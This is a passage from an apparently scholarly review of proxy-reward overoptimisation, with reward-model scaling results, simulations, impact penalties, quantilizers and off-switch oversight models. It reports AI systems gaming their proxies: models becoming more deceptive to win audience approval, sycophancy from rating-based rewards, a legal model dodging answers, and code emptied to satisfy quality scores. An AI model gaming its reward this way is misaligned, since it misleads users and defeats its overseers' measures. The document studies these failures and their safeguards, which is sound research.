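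A true utility that rises and then falls is not enough to show that a proxy is incomplete, because errors in a learned reward model can produce the same curve. A reward model is trained on comparisons between outputs to predict which ones people prefer. It takes the whole output as input, so it need not omit any attribute, but it may overrate unusual outputs, and strong optimisation will find those outputs. More comparisons usually reduce these errors, whereas no amount of data on how many papers a department publishes will show how original they are. The two problems can also occur together, because a reward model will not learn to value an attribute that the people making the comparisons overlook.

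### Errors in learned reward models

The best-known measurements of this curve come from Gao, Schulman and Hilton's *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Because human judgements are expensive, the paper used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in their place. This model labelled 100,000 comparisons, and smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, were trained on those labels to serve as proxies.

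The researchers then optimised a language model's answers against each proxy in two ways. In best-of-n sampling, the language model writes n answers, and the one with the highest proxy score is chosen. The researchers used values of n as high as 60,000. Reinforcement learning changes the language model itself. Under both methods, the gold score rose and then fell, even though the proxy score kept rising.

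They measured the amount of optimisation by the KL divergence, K, which describes how far the probabilities of different answers have moved from those of the original model. If d is the square root of K, these formulas fit the gain in the gold score:

- best-of-n sampling: d(α − βd)
- reinforcement learning: d(α − β log d)

The numbers α and β depend on the proxy, and β gets smaller as the proxy gets larger. In the first formula, the gain peaks at d = α/2β and falls to zero at twice that distance. In the second, it falls to zero at about 2.7 times the distance of the peak. The researchers chose the first formula after seeing results for n up to 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to 60,000.

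A more capable system did not overoptimise more. A language model with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimisation than one with 1.2 billion because it started from a higher score, but its gold score peaked at almost the same K.

Gao and colleagues compare part of the decline to Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, since a reward model may not depend on some relevant feature of an answer. However, they do not identify such a feature or measure anything that the features compete for. Their results are good evidence that optimising a learned reward can backfire, but they don't show that an omitted feature caused the decline.

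Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the best-of-n experiment with newer models to find out how much additional data helps. Their gold model had 70 billion parameters, their proxies had between 0.6 and 4 billion, and n went up to 8,192. They increased the number of comparisons from 600 to 300,000 and recorded the highest gold score that each proxy could reach. This peak grew roughly in line with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons, a quantity that is only 40 per cent greater for 300,000 comparisons than for 600. For the smallest proxy, the plain logarithm fitted about equally well, so the exact formula is less certain than the slow growth.

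Aouad and colleagues' mathematical model also implies that further optimisation need not do harm. Their proofs use a proxy that scores each answer by its expected true reward, given all the comparisons. Optimising such a proxy further cannot lower the expected true reward, and stops raising it once the information in the comparisons is used up. A paper count is not such a proxy, because it does not account for what a very high count implies about originality.

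Updating the proxy during training does not always prevent overoptimisation. *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (2026) describes a proxy trained to predict an expert model's numerical scores. The researchers updated the proxy repeatedly, but the system overoptimised each new version within 200 steps of reinforcement learning. A proxy that also learned from the expert's written feedback was more robust.

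### Simulations with proxies written by hand

Pan and colleagues come closer to the model because they wrote their own proxies and knew how each differed from the true reward. They tested nine proxies in four simulated tasks, mainly by making the agent's neural networks larger. The largest networks had 100 to 10,000 times as many parameters as the smallest, depending on the task. The true reward fell in five of the nine cases.

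The best match is the epidemic proxy that ignores political cost. Each day, the agent can tighten, relax or keep the restrictions, which have five levels. Larger agents tightened them sooner, which kept both intensive-care use and the average level of restrictions low. But they imposed strict rules when there were few visible signs of infection, which could provoke public unrest. The proxy rose while the true reward fell. Health, the economy and political support all depend on the same choice of restrictions, so competition between them is a plausible explanation. Pan and colleagues did not test this by checking how well an agent could do on the proxy while protecting political support.

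In a diabetes simulation, the proxy rewarded lowering the patient's health risk, while the true reward was for lowering the cost of treatment, including insulin and emergency visits. Larger agents lowered the risk but used more insulin, and the total cost rose. Pan and colleagues priced insulin at $0.32 a unit and an emergency visit at $1,350, so avoiding one visit saves money only if it takes fewer than about 4,200 extra units. The limited resource here is money, but the result counts as a failure only for a patient who wants the cheapest treatment, and many patients would pay more for the lower risk.

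In a third example, agents control cars merging onto a highway, and the proxy is average speed instead of commuting time. Smaller agents merged, which slightly slowed the traffic already on the highway. Larger agents stopped their cars on the ramp, so the more numerous cars on the highway could go faster. This raised the average speed, but it also lengthened the average commute because the passengers on the ramp were stuck.

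In four of the five harmful cases, including the highway and the epidemic, the true reward dropped suddenly once the agent reached a certain size. A designer who had tested only smaller agents would have had little warning.

Optimising a proxy further is sometimes harmless. In the video game Riverraid, players score points by destroying enemies. One proxy rewarded the agent for surviving and penalised it for shooting, while the true reward was the game score. The true reward still rose with the proxy, because larger agents survived much longer and earned points by passing checkpoints.

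As agents grew, the true reward fell under one of the four proxies that gave the right quantities the wrong weights, and under four of the five that measured the wrong quantities or too small an area. This fits the earlier calculation that an attribute usually does better with too little weight than with none. But nine proxies are too few to establish a general pattern, and one of the misweighted proxies that had not lowered the true reward with larger agents did lower it when Pan and colleagues trained an agent on it for longer.

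Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, tried to measure how common such declines are. They generated thousands of small artificial environments, such as grids and branching trees, and gave each a random true reward. Each proxy was a mixture of that reward and another random one. They then optimised each proxy under increasing pressure, from very weak to nearly complete. In 19.3 per cent of the experiments, the true reward first rose and then fell.

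Most of their experiments therefore showed no such reversal. The figure depends on which environments and mixtures the researchers chose, so it is not an estimate for real systems. They explain the reversal geometrically. The possible policies form a shape with flat faces and corners, and an optimiser ends up at a corner. If the proxy is close enough to the true reward, both are highest at the same corner, but beyond a critical difference the proxy leads the optimiser to another corner, where the true reward may be lower. The researchers made their proxies by mixing in a random reward, not by leaving out an attribute, so these experiments test misspecified rewards in general.

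### Language models that learn to please an audience

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, measured the proxy and an omitted quality separately in two open language models, each with about 8 billion parameters. The models wrote sales pitches, election messages and social media posts. Another language model, playing an audience of 20 characters, chose between pairs of messages, and El and Zou trained each model on the winners. They told the models to be truthful but did not reward honesty. After training, a separate model checked the messages for false or harmful content.

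The table gives results for the training method that also used the audience's comments. The second column shows how far the trained model's win rate against its original version exceeded 50 per cent.

| Model and task | Gain in win rate (points) | False content before | False content after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, sales | 0.52 | 0.91% | 1.27% |
| Llama, sales | 5.93 | 2.28% | 2.60% |
| Qwen, elections | 3.04 | 5.70% | 7.23% |
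| Llama, elections | 4.87 | 5.08% | 6.41% |
| Qwen, social media | 7.51 | 1.66% | 4.79% |
| Llama, social media | 2.43 | 7.78% | 5.53% |

In five of the six rows, the model became both more popular and less honest. The clearest case is Qwen on social media, where false content nearly tripled. In the sixth row, Llama's posts became more popular and more accurate, but they also encouraged unsafe behaviour more often. Qwen's sales pitches became about 40 per cent more likely to misrepresent the product but won hardly any more customers, so the loss of honesty there does not seem to have been a trade-off for success.

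The abstract pairs a 6.3 per cent increase in sales with a 14.0 per cent rise in deceptive marketing, but the two figures come from different training methods. The method that increased sales by 6.3 per cent, the larger gain, raised deceptive marketing by only 5.7 per cent.

El and Zou also asked people to compare Llama's sales pitches. Participants preferred the trained model's version in 520 of 925 cases, which supports the claim that the proxy improved. The study meets the first two requirements for a match in most of its tasks, but it does not show that honesty and popularity conflict. Researchers could test this by training a model only on winning messages that are also accurate and measuring how much popularity it loses.

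*Better Call Reward* (2026) tracks a legal reasoning model early in its training. Between steps 15 and 45, the model's proxy reward rose from −0.350 to −0.088, while its accuracy on 84 held-out questions fell from 50 to 33 per cent. The model had learned to avoid committing to an answer, which conflicts fairly directly with accuracy because a model cannot answer a question correctly without answering it. The evidence is limited, since the fall amounts to 14 answers and the paper reports only three points on the curve.

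### Coding agents

Researchers can measure different qualities of code separately, such as whether it works, how secure it is and how easily others can maintain it. But *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026), a review of techniques for improving code written by language models, found that the researchers in only 15 of 124 studies measured any quality they were not trying to improve.

One study in the review closely matches the model. A reward based only on code quality led a language model to produce empty programs, or programs containing only comments, because these contain nothing to criticise. The code was safer but worked less well. Quality and function compete here because every working line could lower the score.

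In other cases the conflict is small or absent. Compared with standard training, a security method called SafeCoder raised the security score of the language model Phi-2 from 69.9 to 90.9 and lowered its score for solving programming problems from 48.3 to 46.1. It left the problem-solving score of another model, StarCoder-1B, unchanged.

Changing the weights in a reward can also have effects that do not follow from the theoretical model. *Improving LLM-Generated Process Model Quality Through Reinforcement Learning* (2026) studies language models that produce diagrams of business processes. The researchers scored several kinds of quality and varied their weights in the reward. One language model, Qwen, came to produce diagrams that were easier to understand but broke more of the notation's rules, whichever quality the weights favoured. An ideal maximiser would not give up more of a quality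 because its weight had increased, so some of this failure must come from the training process.

Evidence from trained coding agents is mixed. *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?* (2026) used pairs of programming tasks in which the second builds on the first. Agent code and human code could both pass the tests for the first task, yet an agent might complete the second task only when it started from the human code. The paper concludes that agent code creates maintenance problems that accumulate as others build on it, and that existing benchmarks don't measure these problems.

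On the other hand, *Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026) followed 37,623 proposed code changes from five commercial agents and comparable human programmers, including 90 days of maintenance after acceptance. Overall, the agents' code had fewer warning signs of security problems than the human code, and no agent created more maintenance work per line than people did. Developers reversed changes by one agent, Codex, half as often as changes by people, and those by another, Devin, 1.3 times as often.

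These results may be compatible, because reviewers can reject bad code before it enters a project, and 90 days may be too short for some problems to appear. Neither study compares an agent at different stages of optimisation, so neither can show whether further training on a proxy, such as passing tests, makes the agent's code harder to maintain.

### Why The Compliance Gap does not qualify

*The Compliance Gap* (Shin, 2026) compared what AI systems said they would do with records of what they did. For example, a user might ask a system to open 50 files one at a time. Under the default wording, the six models usually said they would, but none did so in any of 60 sessions. They used a single command to process all the files instead.

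This is a measured difference between words and actions, but it is not evidence of overoptimisation, because Shin did not optimise a proxy further and test whether compliance fell. He attributes the failures to training that rewards what a model writes regardless of what it does, but he did not observe the rewards used to train the six models. One correction from the user also repaired the behaviour, without retraining, in all 30 sessions that tested it.

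Shin also offers a theorem that such training makes the gap inevitable, but it establishes only that some of the policies that earn the highest reward for their text serve the user better than others. An agent that is indifferent between these policies has no reason to choose a worse one. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, the agent does have a reason, because choosing the worse policy frees resources. Saving effort by processing files together might give an agent a similar reason, but Shin's experiments did not measure whether it raised the reward.

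### Sycophancy and engagement in deployed products

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, because it had made the system excessively flattering. OpenAI wrote that May that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believed that this and other changes had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The results of OpenAI's standard tests and user trials looked good. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific pre-release test for sycophancy and released the update.

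This resembles the model because users' approval was easy to measure and candour was not measured. But OpenAI changed the proxy instead of optimising a fixed one further. By its own account, the old reward signal still restrained flattery to some extent, so the new mixture still gave candour some weight, but too little. OpenAI also combined several changes in one update, so the episode cannot show how much harm the ratings alone did.

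Ranking on social media is the closest real counterpart to the stylised recommendation system. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli et al., 2025) audited Twitter's engagement-based ranking by comparing the posts it selected with those the same users would have seen in reverse chronological order. The ranking showed people more angry posts and more hostility towards their political opponents, and users said these posts made them feel worse about the other side. Users did not prefer the political posts that the ranking selected. Because screen space is limited and each post takes the place of another, this is good field evidence that ranking for engagement can displace content people value.

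Evidence from Facebook and Instagram is less worrying. In *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?* (2023), Guess and colleagues replaced some users' ranked feeds with chronological ones during the 2020 US election. These users spent much less time on the platforms, which confirms that the usual ranking increased engagement. But their political polarisation did not change significantly over three months, and they saw more content from untrustworthy sources, so the usual ranking had apparently reduced exposure to it.

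Both studies compare engagement ranking with chronological order. They show the overall effect of engagement ranking, but not whether a platform that already uses it would do more harm by optimising for engagement further.

### Why no experiment can show an unlimited loss

Every experiment ends after a finite amount of optimisation, and most measure the outcome on a scale with a lowest value. Accuracy cannot fall below zero, and Karwowski and colleagues rescaled every true reward to lie between 0 and 1. The gold score that Gao and colleagues measured must also have a lowest value, because a language model with a fixed vocabulary and a maximum answer length can write only finitely many answers. Gao and colleagues describe the eventual loss as unbounded, and their fitted formulas fall without limit as d increases, but this extrapolates far beyond the data.

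Under Theorem 2, each lower level of utility may need a lower floor, so the theorem does not predict an unlimited loss in a single experiment with finite floors. Researchers could therefore test it by running the same agent in a series of simulations, each with a lower floor than the last, and checking whether the final utility keeps falling. This could confirm the pattern only down to the lowest floor they tried. Below that, the claim would still depend on the proof and on whether the real system satisfies its assumptions.

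## Does it help to limit what the agent changes or how far it optimises?

Limits on the agent can prevent overoptimisation, but each kind requires something the principal may not have. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, an agent that leaves the unmentioned attributes unchanged does no harm if its proxy weights the mentioned ones correctly, but this requires protecting attributes that nobody listed. Limits on the amount of optimisation avoid that difficulty but require a safe starting behaviour or a good idea of when to stop.

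### Holding the unmentioned attributes fixed

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell state in their Proposition 2 that the proxy equals true utility in every state the agent passes through if two conditions hold. Every unmentioned attribute must keep its starting value along the agent's whole path, and the proxy must be true utility with those starting values filled in, so that only the mentioned attributes can vary.

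The proof consists of substituting the starting values, and one of Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's reviewers called the proposition "more a definition than a theorem". The guarantee is still strong, because every gain in the proxy is an equal gain in true utility throughout the optimisation, however long the agent runs.

In the recommendation example, true utility is a sum, so filling in the fixed values only adds a constant. The designers can therefore keep rewarding ad revenue plus engagement quality. The table shows the results from three starting states, with the attributes ordered as ad revenue, engagement quality, diversity and well-being.

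| Starting state | True utility at the start | Final utility if diversity and well-being stay fixed | Final utility without that restriction |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 7, 7) | 16 | 16 | 14.14 |
| (1, 1, 5, 5) | 12 | 20 | 14.14 |
| (1, 1, 3, 3) | 8 | 18.81 | 14.14 |

At (1, 1, 7, 7), the agent has no spare resources and may not take any from diversity or well-being, so it can gain nothing. At (1, 1, 5, 5), 48 units of resource are unused, and the agent uses them to raise both rewarded attributes to 5. This gives (5, 5, 5, 5), the best feasible state.

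The restriction therefore prevents both the loss from the first state and the trade that would have raised utility from 16 to 20. If the designers instead reward ad revenue and diversity, the agent can make part of that trade by moving resources between those two attributes, ending at (5, 1, 5, 7), where utility is 18.

Proposition 2 also depends on the proxy's weights. Suppose the system starts at (5, 5, 5, 5) and the proxy counts ad revenue ten times as heavily as engagement quality. The agent then moves to (7.04, 0.70, 5, 5), and utility falls from 20 to 17.74 even though diversity and well-being don't change.

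A less rigid rule would let each unmentioned attribute fall by a limited amount, and would work by raising the floors. Starting from (1, 1, 7, 7), we calculate that final utility rises to 19.48 with a limit of 1 and to 20 with a limit of 2. It is 18.81 with a limit of 4, and a limit of 7 has no effect.

*An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) puts a limit on harm first and lets the agent pursue its objective within it. The paper contrasts this with the method of Saisubramanian and colleagues, which puts the assigned task first and reduces side effects within a "slack", an allowed loss of task performance. In the recommendation example, even a small slack helps a great deal. If the agent accepts 90 per cent of the highest proxy score and uses the freed resource for diversity and well-being, utility ends at 18.89 instead of 14.14.

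### Attributes nobody listed, and a growing tree

All these calculations assume that the designers can name diversity and well-being. If they can, holding the two fixed takes less knowledge than adding them to the proxy, because the designers do not need to know how much each is worth. But the designers still need to measure both, or at least know which actions affect them, and they may have left well-being out of the proxy because they could not measure it. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell acknowledge that it is difficult to keep an agent from affecting a large, unknown set of attributes.

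Another reviewer of Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's paper argued that holding the attributes outside the proxy constant is often undesirable, even where it is easy. For example, if a tree is growing and its height is not in the proxy, the agent has to keep cutting it back to the same height. The reviewer concluded that the method suits only environments where the agent is the sole source of change, and kept this view after the authors replied.

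The tree is a problem because the rule compares the world with its starting state. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) points out that this comparison can penalise an agent for changes it did not cause. One alternative is to compare the world with how it would have developed without the agent. If the tree would have grown from 10 to 13 metres anyway, the agent has no reason to touch it.

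This baseline also has a flaw. If an agent saves a patient's life, the world differs from what it would have been without the agent for as long as the patient lives. A penalty on that difference would give the agent a reason to undo the rescue once it had collected its reward.

A *stepwise inaction* baseline avoids this by comparing each action with doing nothing at that moment. The penalty applies once to each effect and never to doing nothing. However, once an agent has been penalised for felling the tree by mistake, it has no further reason to plant another.

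### Relative reachability and attainable utility

Practical impact measures try to protect unlisted attributes by penalising changes in what the agent could still do. One of them, *relative reachability*, penalises actions that make other states harder to reach than they would have been under the baseline. For example, a robot that breaks a vase can no longer reach any state in which the vase is intact. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (2018) defines the reachability of a state as the expected value of γᴺ under the best policy for getting there, where N is the number of steps the agent needs and γ is a number between 0 and 1. With γ at 0.9, a state three steps away has a reachability of 0.73, and an unreachable state has a reachability of 0. As γ approaches 1, distance matters less and reachability approaches the probability of ever arriving.

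This protects reversibility, but not necessarily utility. In the recommendation example, an agent that has pushed diversity and well-being to 0 can still return to (1, 1, 7, 7), because the model allows it to reverse its path. With γ at 1, it would therefore incur no penalty for the loss. The measure would help more on a real platform if a damaged community could not recover.

*Attainable utility preservation* (AUP) uses a set of auxiliary goals instead of states. For each goal, the designer calculates how much reward the agent could still collect after an action and how much it could collect after doing nothing. The penalty adds up the absolute differences:

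adjusted reward = reward − w × (sum of absolute differences ÷ total attainable after doing nothing)

Suppose that, after doing nothing, a robot could collect 10, 10 and 20 on three auxiliary goals. Knocking over a vase on the way to a delivery would change these to 10, 4 and 22. The impact is the loss of 6 on the second goal plus the gain of 2 on the third, which makes 8. Dividing by the original total of 40 gives a penalty of 0.2, which is then multiplied by the weight w. If the quick route past the vase earns 1 and a longer, harmless route earns 0.9, the robot takes the longer route only if w is above 0.5.

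*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) explains that AUP relies on the idea that an action with large effects on many auxiliary goals probably has a large effect on the true goal too. The protection therefore depends on the choice of auxiliary goals. If breaking a vase affects none of them, AUP does not discourage it. AUP also measures changes in the agent's own options, as *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* observes. A robot that keeps the neighbours awake at night may be just as able to pursue every goal as before, so AUP may not penalise it.

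*Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (2021), a review, identifies three choices that are difficult in practice: the baseline, how to measure deviation from it, and the strength of the penalty. Overman and Bayati address the strength of the penalty. They replace AUP's calculations of attainable reward with scores from several "overseers", which can be smaller AI models. The penalty for an action is the total difference between the overseers' scores for it and for a designated safe action. After each action, the system adds η × (loss − target) to the penalty weight, where the loss measures the harm done and η sets the speed of adjustment. With η at 0.1 and a target of 10 per cent, a full violation raises the weight by 0.09 and a harmless action lowers it by 0.01.

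They tested the method on MACHIAVELLI, a set of text-based adventure games with labels for unethical choices such as deception and theft. Claude Sonnet 4.5 rated how useful each available action was, and five instances of the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5 acted as overseers. The table gives averages over ten runs of 100 steps in one game.

| Method | Violation rate | Game reward |
|---|---|---|
| Always the safe action | 0% | 35.0 |
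| Target of 5% | 6.2% | 39.5 |
| Target of 10% | 10.9% | 49.0 |
| Target of 15% | 12.7% | 55.5 |
| No penalty | 21.5% | 54.0 |

With a target of 15 per cent, the system earned about as much reward as it did without a penalty and committed about 40 per cent fewer violations, which Overman and Bayati slightly overstate as halving the rate. Stricter targets reduced the reward.

They also prove that the average loss approaches the target or goes below it, whatever situations arise, but the guarantee is weak over short runs. If a penalty weight of 1 is enough to make the system always choose the safe action, the weight starts at 0, and η is 0.1, the average loss can exceed the target by up to 11 percentage points after 100 steps and up to 0.11 points after 10,000.

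We can learn little from these results about attributes that nobody listed. The system counted violations in the benchmark's own categories after every step, and the safe action was the one with the fewest violations. A designer who can count these violations could also include them in the proxy. Overman and Bayati note that the method assumes a safe action is available and that it suits long-run rates better than very rare catastrophes. The method relaxes after every harmless step, so it is a poor defence against a harm that can happen only once.

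### The Goldilocks theorem

Designers can also leave the attributes as they are and limit how strongly the agent optimises. Besides its information bound, *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* has a theorem about this approach, called "Goldilocks' Law".

The baseline here is a policy chosen at random from the best *uninformed* policies, those that a designer could pick without knowing anything about the environment or the true reward. Let V₀ be the average true reward from this baseline. The agent then learns about its environment and chooses a probability for each policy so as to maximise

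λ × (expected proxy reward) − (KL divergence from the baseline)

The second term penalises the agent for moving away from the baseline, and λ is the optimisation pressure. When λ is 0, the agent follows the baseline, and as λ grows, the proxy matters more. The solution multiplies each policy's baseline probability by exp(λ × its expected proxy reward), then rescales the results to add up to 1.

The theorem requires a finite number of policies and outcomes. It also requires some chance that, in the environment the agent actually faces, some of the baseline policies are truly better than others. Then, for any limit on information, however small, there are a proxy within that limit and a pressure above 0 that together yield more than V₀ on average. The proof has four steps:

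1. Build the proxy by multiplying the true reward by a small number η and adding independent random noise. A smaller η makes the proxy carry less information.
2. At λ = 0, the agent follows the baseline and earns V₀ on average.
3. As λ rises from 0, the true reward initially changes at a rate of η times the average variance in true reward among the baseline policies. The noise has no effect on this rate because it averages out.
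4. By the theorem's condition, that variance is above 0. The true reward therefore rises at first, and some small λ gives more than V₀.

An invented example shows why optimisation pressure should be neither too weak nor too strong. Of 1,000 baseline policies, 499 are useful, with a true reward of 0.1 and a proxy reward of 1, and 500 are useless, with 0 for both. The last one exploits a flaw in the proxy, so its proxy reward is 3 but its true reward is −1.

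| Pressure λ | Average proxy reward | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.049 |
| 0.5 | 0.63 | 0.059 |
| 1 | 0.75 | 0.062 |
| 2 | 1.07 | −0.008 |
| 3 | 1.84 | −0.381 |
| 5 | 2.96 | −0.975 |

A designer who saw only the proxy column could not tell where to stop. The theorem proves that a suitable pressure exists but gives no way to find it without information about the true reward.

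The proof also shows only that some proxy works, not that the designer's does. Its proxy is a scaled-down copy of the true reward plus unrelated noise, whereas the error in an incomplete proxy depends on the omitted attributes. If the flaw in the example gave the last policy a proxy reward of 30 instead of 3, any optimisation pressure above 0 would do worse than the baseline. Slight optimisation helps only if the proxy and the true reward are positively correlated across the baseline's policies, which is close to what Laidlaw and colleagues require of a reasonable proxy.

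Developers often use a similar penalty, based on KL divergence, to keep a language model close to the original during training. Kwa and colleagues show that this does not solve the problem when the error in the reward is heavy-tailed, because the penalty for making a rare but extreme output more likely is small. For example, raising the probability of an output from one in a million to 1 per cent produces a KL divergence of only about 0.08. If the proxy reward for that output is large enough, the gain in reward far exceeds the penalty. Kwa and colleagues found thin tails in two real reward models, so this failure may be uncommon in practice.

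Doing better than V₀ is also a modest achievement. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) instead compares performance with the value the designer would get without deploying any agent. An untrained warehouse robot that bumps into shelves may be worse than no robot, and so may a slightly better one. The agent also gives up every strategy that the baseline policy never uses, because adopting one would make the KL divergence infinite.

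### Early stopping

A designer can instead stop the optimisation early, after a set time or at a set proxy score. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* treats both early stopping and the penalty for leaving a baseline as ways to limit how much an agent learns about its environment.

To choose the best stopping point, the designer needs to know how much the omitted attributes are worth. In the department example, true utility peaks at a paper count of 7.07, or 71 per cent of the maximum. If a point of originality were worth three times as much as a point for papers, the peak would come at 3.16, or 32 per cent. The designer cannot tell these cases apart from the proxy score alone. A stopping score also does not limit how the agent gets there, so a wasteful agent may do serious damage before it reaches that score.

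A time limit can cap the damage, whichever route the agent takes, if the designer knows how fast the agent can act. If no attribute can fall by more than 0.1 points an hour, none can fall by more than 1 point in ten hours. The limit caps gains in the same way.

Experiments on a smaller system may help to set a stopping point for a larger one, since Gao and colleagues' two language models peaked after almost the same amount of optimisation. But relying on this is risky, because Pan and colleagues found sudden drops in larger agents.

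### Quantilizers

In 2015 Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed the *quantilizer*, an agent that ranks the options in a baseline distribution by their proxy score and picks at random from the top fraction q, rather than looking for the maximum. The baseline might be the actions that people would take in the same situation. If several options tie at the cut-off, the version in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) divides the remaining probability among them in proportion to their baseline probabilities. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) introduces the idea with the example of an agent whose objective is to make money on the stock market, with no penalty for crashing it.

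The guarantee follows from the sampling, which gives an option with a baseline probability of p a probability of at most p/q. If q is 0.1, no option becomes more than ten times as likely as before, so the expected harm is at most ten times that of the baseline. The designer needs a baseline that rarely causes serious harm, but does not need to know which options are harmful or which attributes the proxy omits.

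With the 1,000 policies from the earlier example, a quantilizer that samples from the top half has an average true reward of 0.098, higher than at any optimisation pressure in the table. The average is 0.089 if it samples from the top 10%, and −0.01 if it samples from the top 1%. These figures stay the same if the flawed policy's proxy reward rises from 3 to 30, because a quantilizer uses only the order of the scores. In contrast, an extreme proxy reward can outweigh a KL penalty.

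The principal gives up the chance of finding something exceptional. To be likely to choose a strategy that the baseline produces only once in a million attempts, the agent needs a q of about one in a million, which also allows harmful options to become a million times as likely as under the baseline. The guarantee also weakens over a series of decisions. If an agent samples separately from the top tenth at each of ten steps, a harmful sequence of actions can become up to ten billion times as likely. Applying the limit once, to a complete plan, keeps the factor at ten, but the agent then has to rank whole plans before it acts.

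## Does it help to revise the proxy as the world changes?

Revising the proxy can make a harmful optimisation beneficial if the agent wastes nothing and moves slowly enough for the principal to keep up. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove this for a principal who always knows which attributes matter most at the margin, but methods that require less knowledge have weaker guarantees.

### Checking on the agent at intervals

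In the interactive version of the model, the principal checks on the agent at regular intervals. At each check, they see every state the agent has passed through, then keep the proxy, replace it or switch the agent off. Once off, the agent leaves the state unchanged. If the principal never changes the proxy, the interactive version is the same as the original model.

With an off switch, a loss is no longer certain, because the principal can guarantee a gain of zero by switching the agent off before it does anything. According to Proposition 3, they cannot guarantee anything better. In the worst case, the agent raises a rewarded attribute at a tiny rate ε and lowers an omitted one at the rate 1/ε. If ε is 0.01, ad revenue rises by 0.01 an hour while diversity falls by 100 an hour, so diversity drops from 7 to 0 in about four minutes. More frequent checks do not help, because ε could be even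 smaller.

The proof doesn't account for the floors, so it applies only when an omitted attribute can still fall. At (1, 1, 0, 0), diversity and well-being are already at their floors, so a principal who rewards the sum of the other two attributes is certain to gain.

### An agent that wastes nothing

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell call Proposition 3 unsatisfying and add the assumption that the agent is *efficient*, meaning it lowers an attribute only to raise the proxy. Formally, it moves to a state only if no other feasible state has at least as high a proxy score while changing no attribute by more and at least one by less.

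Suppose the agent starts at (1, 1, 7, 7) and the principal rewards ad revenue and engagement quality. An efficient agent can move to (5, 5, 1, 7), because a smaller cut in diversity would not free enough of the resource. It cannot move to (5, 5, 0, 0), because (5, 5, 5, 5) has the same proxy score and requires smaller cuts.

Under Theorem 3, a proxy that can include J attributes should use the J with the highest sensitivity, which is the utility gained per unit of resource. The proxy is true utility with the omitted attributes fixed at their current values. Near the current state, every efficient move that raises this proxy also raises true utility.

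In the recommendation example, an attribute's sensitivity is 1 divided by twice its value. At (1, 1, 7, 7), this is 0.5 for ad revenue and engagement quality and about 0.07 for diversity and well-being. Moving a little of the resource from diversity to ad revenue therefore gains about seven times as much utility as it loses.

The proof has four steps:

1. The J rewarded attributes must be strictly more sensitive than the others. Since sensitivities change continuously, this remains true throughout some neighbourhood of the current state.
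2. An efficient agent never raises an omitted attribute, because that would use up some of the resource without raising the proxy. It also never leaves idle what it frees by lowering one. Everything it takes from the omitted attributes therefore goes to the rewarded ones.
3. Each unit of resource that moves in this way adds more utility than it removes.
4. Step 3 treats the sensitivities as constant. The resulting error grows with the square of the distance moved, while the gain grows in proportion to the distance, so the gain is larger if the move is small enough.

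The published proof omits the case where an efficient agent lowers one rewarded attribute to raise another. The inequality behind step 3 holds only for rewarded attributes that rise. The theorem is still true, because an efficient agent makes such a swap only if it raises the proxy, and the proxy values both attributes correctly near the current state.

One of Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's reviewers compared the theorem to a step of gradient descent, the standard method of improving a function by small moves in the steepest direction. Unlike in ordinary gradient descent, the principal uses only the largest components of the gradient.

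### How often the principal has to check

In Proposition 4, which builds on the theorem, the principal chooses a new set of attributes at every check, and utility keeps rising as long as the agent cannot leave the neighbourhood before the next check. The agent's maximum speed multiplied by the time between checks must therefore be smaller than the neighbourhood's radius.

In the recommendation example, the radius at (1, 1, 7, 7) is 8.49, the straight-line distance to the nearest states where an efficient agent could bring utility back down to 16, such as (7, 1, 1, 7). If the agent moves at most 0.1 an hour, the principal can leave it alone for almost 85 hours. At (4, 4, 4.36, 7), the radius is only 0.51, because the agent can cancel any gain by reaching (4.36, 4, 4, 7). The principal then has to check about every five hours.

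The guarantee ends when the J + 1 most sensitive attributes are equally sensitive, because the principal must then omit one that matters as much as those in the proxy. This can happen before utility reaches its maximum. For example, if the agent takes only from diversity, the attributes approach (4.12, 4.12, 4.12, 7), where utility is 19.37, below the maximum of 20.

### Exchanging the most and least sensitive attributes

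Proposition 5 shows that revision does reach the maximum when combined with the earlier method of holding unmentioned attributes fixed. At each check, the principal rewards only the most sensitive and the least sensitive attribute, and the agent must leave the others unchanged.

| Step | Rewarded pair | State afterwards | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | None | (1, 1, 7, 7) | 16 |
| First exchange | Ad revenue and diversity | (5, 1, 5, 7) | 18 |
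| Second exchange | Engagement quality and well-being | (5, 5, 5, 5) | 20 |

At the start, two attributes tie for most sensitive and two tie for least sensitive, and the table uses the first from each tie. Engagement quality and well-being use 50 of the 100 units. The rewarded pair gets the other 50, and its sum is highest when each attribute in the pair is 5. Engagement quality is then the most sensitive attribute and well-being the least. The second exchange makes all four attributes equal.

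In the general proof, the proxy equals true utility while everything outside the pair stays fixed, so utility never falls. Since utility cannot exceed its maximum, it settles at some level. At that level the sensitivities must all be equal, or another exchange would raise utility further. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell assume that true utility is concave and the constraint convex, so a state with equal sensitivities and no unused resources is the best feasible one. They say the method also needs an efficient agent, but this proof does not use efficiency.

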